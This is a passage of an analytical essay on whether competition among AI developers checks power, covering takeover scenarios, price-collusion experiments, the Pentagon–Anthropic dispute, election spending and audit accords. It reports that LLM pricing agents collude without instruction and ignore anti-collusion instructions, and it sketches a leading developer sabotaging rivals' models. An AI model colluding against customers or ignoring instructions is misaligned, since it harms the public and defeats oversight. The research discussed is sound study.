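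He thinks the other powers would combine to stop the leading power from taking over. He reasons from multiplayer strategy games, in which the strongest player grows fastest and would win if left alone, but the others usually form an alliance against him. He admits that real empires combined less readily than players in these games do, because they communicated slowly and wanted things other than relative power.

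He also observes that these games usually end with two evenly matched alliances in permanent war. Two equal blocs get the highest possible score on the polarization index, which is linked to civil war. So even if coalitions stop any one power from ruling, they may still leave people in the kind of division Adam Smith feared.

Competition also gives customers some power, because a developer that mistreats them may lose them to a rival that offers better terms. This protects the people and firms that pay for AI. It does much less for people whom a customer uses the AI to watch, rank or dismiss, because they don't choose the developer.

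### When a leader pulls away

Whether a coalition can contain a leader depends on how fast AI improves compared with how far behind the rivals are. Suppose every developer's capability doubles at the same steady rate, power is proportional to capability, and a leader has three rivals, each three months behind.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's power relative to each rival | Leader's share of all four developers' power |
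|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 28% |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 32% |
| 3 months | 2 times | 40% |
| 1 month | 8 times | 73% |

The leader outweighs all three rivals together if the doubling time is below about 1.9 months. Millidge doubts that progress will be that fast, because training a new model usually takes three to six months and building data centres takes longer. He acknowledges that an AI might learn to improve itself without being retrained, which would remove much of the delay.

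The example assumes that the rivals know how far ahead the leader is. If the leader keeps its best model for its own use, they may not find out in time. The example also assumes that the leader leaves them alone. Millidge thinks the most obvious way for a leader to make its advantage permanent would be to break into its rivals' computers and corrupt or delete their models. He thinks defenders usually have the advantage in computer security, but suspects that a sufficiently advanced AI would be very good at attack.

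### When rivals agree

A leading faction does not have to defeat its rivals if they are willing to share power. A few companies can coordinate more easily than many can, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already meet through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded in 2023. They also want many of the same things, such as cheap electricity, limited liability for what their models do and permission to train on copyrighted work. None of them has a reason to stop the others from getting these, even if everyone else is worse off as a result. Rivals who restrain one another may therefore do nothing to protect outsiders. In the coalition model, for example, the seven secure rivals can oppress everyone else.

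AI may also make separate factions think alike. Three governments advised by the same model may make the same mistaken judgement at the same time. Different models can share errors too. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If factions leave their decisions to such systems, there are fewer independent judgements than factions.

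### What AI agents do in price experiments

Madison expected people who could not communicate to find it hard to act together. Economists have tested this by replacing the people in laboratory markets with AI systems that set prices.

The early experiments used Q-learning, in which a program tries many prices and gradually learns which are most profitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that such programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it by charging low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

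Language models do not need the long training that Q-learning programs do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of language-model agents to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting cooperation or saying that the competitor was a machine. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions mattered a good deal, and one set of instructions led to profits close to a monopolist's.

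To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set much higher prices. Reasoning about avoiding price wars was therefore part of the cause, although nobody had told the agents to avoid them. An August 2026 version of the article reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a more capable model.

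In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level when there were two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. People in the earlier laboratory markets, who chose quantities instead of prices, usually stopped colluding in groups of three if they could not talk. It may therefore take more AI agents than people for competition to work.

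Some differences between the sellers also reduced collusion. The price rise fell from 22 to 10 per cent when one of two sellers cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could see less of its competitor's past prices. But a difference in size between two versions of the model hardly mattered. The larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level. Unequal AI powers might similarly settle into leading and following instead of checking each other.

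Different companies' models can also collude with one another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in various combinations for 200 rounds. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller earned 0.08 a round. At 2.05, the price that maximized joint profit, each earned 0.20. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each, so each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the rest.

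Four copies of Anthropic's Claude earned 79 per cent of the extra profit available from colluding, compared with 72 per cent for four copies of Google's Gemini and 24 per cent for four of DeepSeek's model. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT earned none of it, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. On average, Lee found no significant difference between markets that mixed models and markets that used copies of a single model, though markets with one of each model were less collusive than the average single-model market.

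The two studies suggest that no fixed number of AI rivals reliably prevents collusion. In one experiment, collusion weakened with four sellers and failed with five, but in the other, four copies of Claude came fairly close to a monopoly's profit. An unusual model could also change the outcome. Two GPT sellers kept any of Lee's markets from settling, and adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive.

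Rivals can also avoid competing by dividing up what they want. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which two AI sellers could each supply two goods. Each left its rival the good that the rival made more cheaply. States or companies might divide territories or industries, much as the farm agencies Lowi described divided their programmes. Each state or company would then be safe from the others, and the people under it would have nobody else to turn to.

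These experiments have some support from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that profit margins rose where both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. Still, the experiments are only a rough guide to politics. The sellers met repeatedly, could see each other's prices and had only one aim. A seizure of power would probably happen once and in secret, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds or punish cheating in later ones. That makes it harder for rivals to collude in a takeover, but also harder for them to deter one.

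### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how rival companies behave when one of them refuses a government. Anthropic's contracts barred the American military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. That is a fair point in a democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. But voters also have an interest in not being watched, and surveillance could help a president stay in office.

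On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with the company.

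OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but its timing made Anthropic easier to replace. Others in the industry were more helpful: employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, as did Microsoft. Customers also reacted, sending Claude to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Within days, OpenAI revised its agreement to rule out the surveillance of Americans more explicitly.

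A company's refusal restrains a government only if the government cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Suppose each developer would agree to some abusive use with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A government with six possible suppliers then has an 88 per cent chance that at least one will agree, compared with 30 per cent if it has only one. Having more suppliers protects customers from a greedy company, but it also helps an abusive customer get around a scrupulous one. If an open-weight model is good enough for the job, the government may not need any company's consent.

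The courts gave Anthropic more protection than its competitors did, though the judges disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. On 25 September a court of appeals in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary.

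Even the first ruling gave Anthropic no veto over what the military does. The Pentagon remained free to change suppliers and planned to finish removing Claude by the end of September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. The court could stop officials from punishing a company for its opinions, but it did not decide whether another company's AI could be used for the surveillance Anthropic had refused.

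### AI money in the midterm elections

AI factions opposed each other more directly in congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wanted light federal regulation and no separate state laws. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had received half of its $80 million from Anthropic when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had its own committee, which aimed partly to resist state regulation.

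The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but Leading the Future lost some support as a result of its victory. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

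According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's win rate overstates its success because many of its candidates had safe seats. Some winners also disappointed it, including Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who came out in favour of state regulation of AI after the network had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

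Voters mattered more than either network in many races. Two-thirds of them said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. The results show that some of the richest people in AI could still end up on the losing side of an election, but they don't measure how much influence the money bought, because a strong national swing explains much of the Democrats' success.

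Competition between the networks gave voters some protection, because neither could present its views as those of the whole industry. But both promoted AI and drew most of their money from technology, so voters who wanted much less AI had no comparable group on their side. Miller and colleagues report that the networks concentrated on primaries and largely withdrew from the general election. Fewer people vote in primaries, so each dollar can have more effect. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate without mentioning AI, as Schattschneider would have expected from a group that feared drawing more people into the argument.

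The constitution also favours whichever side wants nothing to change. A federal law must pass both houses, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. So Leading the Future does not need a majority in Congress to prevent regulation. Madison's vetoes protect people against new laws, but here they also protect the companies, which may be the ones that need restraining.

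### Laws and promises the rivals agree on

OpenAI and Anthropic were in practice on opposite sides of the election, yet they have supported some of the same laws. Both welcomed New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, and also asked for a national law. The act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI's president nonetheless helped pay for a campaign against the act's author.

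Joint support for a law can be a deal that harms the public. Stigler thought established firms often want rules that keep newcomers out. The RAISE Act is a poor example of this because it applies mainly to the largest developers and leaves small ones alone. But both companies already published safety plans, so the law may have required them to change little. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of restraint if the law had required them to give up something they wanted.

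The White House accord of 29 September brought nearly all the main American developers together. Each promised four layers of control:

1. technical safeguards that monitor its models and keep them from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team to check that the safeguards work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of its board to oversee the rest.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). He also described the approach as self-policing (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. Members of the administration's task force have since met the six companies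 and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a standard way of testing. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Auditors under the accord can report a problem but cannot stop a release, because the company's own board makes the final decision. The companies cannot veto one another's releases either. OpenAI could not hold back an unsafe Google model, though it would have the knowledge to spot the problem and a commercial reason to complain.

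The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Common standards could help, because a developer that spends longer on safety tests may otherwise lose customers to one that does not. But regular meetings would also make it easier for the companies to agree on less useful things, such as which tests to avoid, much as talking helped people in the laboratory markets to collude. There is no public evidence that the AI companies have made such agreements, and the accord is too recent to judge by its results.

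### More developers or more vetoes

The obvious way to recover Madison's protection is to have more developers. Governments could break up large companies, pay for public AI systems or encourage open-weight models. The price experiments somewhat support this, since collusion usually weakened when there were more sellers or the sellers were less alike. More independent developers would also give customers more choice and make it easier to combine against a leader.

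But dividing a company does not by itself make its rivals stronger. Suppose a leader has 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power and three rivals have 20 per cent each. If a government splits each rival in two, the coalition against the leader still has 60 per cent, but six members must now agree instead of three. Splitting the leader would help more. A new developer helps only if it has its own chips and a reason to oppose the others, and it becomes one more group that could do harm alone.

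More rivals may also mean more racing. A developer that needs four months to test a new model properly can finish the tests and still release first if its nearest rival is eight months behind, but it would lose the lead if the rival were two months behind. Millidge thinks racing matters less where no one can win permanently, because a developer that falls behind loses only some of its market. But he points out that people who fear domination by a single AI have a reason to keep the race close, since a small lead is harder to turn into permanent control. A close race that prevents a takeover therefore also leaves each developer less time to test its model.

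Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a "Madisonian architecture" that combines competition with assigned powers. They treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Public, private and open-source developers would compete. Local communities could refuse the use of an AI system. An AI's authority would expire unless renewed, and people could override AI in high-stakes decisions. Independent central bodies could demand documents and punish violations, and the law would keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing.

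The plan improves on a simple count of factions because it gives named people the power to say no. Its local vetoes resemble what the 43 cities did to data centres in November. But a city that refuses a data centre may only push it to another city, and a city that bans an AI system from its offices cannot stop a company from building a more dangerous one elsewhere. Treating AI as a separate actor could also mislead, because an AI that does whatever its owner wants is part of the owner's faction and does not check it.

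People with vetoes also need a reason to use them. Madison tied the president's ambition to the powers of his office, but an AI regulator who hopes to work for a developer later may prefer to approve its model. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves warn that committees could multiply while decisions stall. Vetoes can also block useful systems, such as one that finds cancers earlier, and people would die because of the delay.

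Some experimental evidence supports outside enforcement. Lee describes a test in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of stopping AI sellers from colluding in a simulated market. Instructions that forbade collusion did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. The experimenters controlled the market's rules, so the test does not show that a real agency could do as well. It does count against relying only on promises, whether a company writes them into its model's instructions or signs them at the White House.

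An auditor could have real power if a public body chose and paid it, and if companies could not release their most capable models without the auditor's approval. To reduce the risk of capture, the law could require approval from two auditors who answer to different bodies, such as Congress and the states. If each auditor independently had a 0.3 chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that both would approve it is 0.09. But if both rely on tests that the developer supplies, they may make the same mistake, and the risk could stay close to 0.3.

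The auditors would also need someone to enforce their decisions. A company can ignore an order to hold back a model if the police, the courts and the army all depend on its AI and cannot replace it. That dependence is the best argument for the public AI systems that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend, but such systems could leave the government itself unchecked, since a government with its own AI and chips has less need of anyone's consent.
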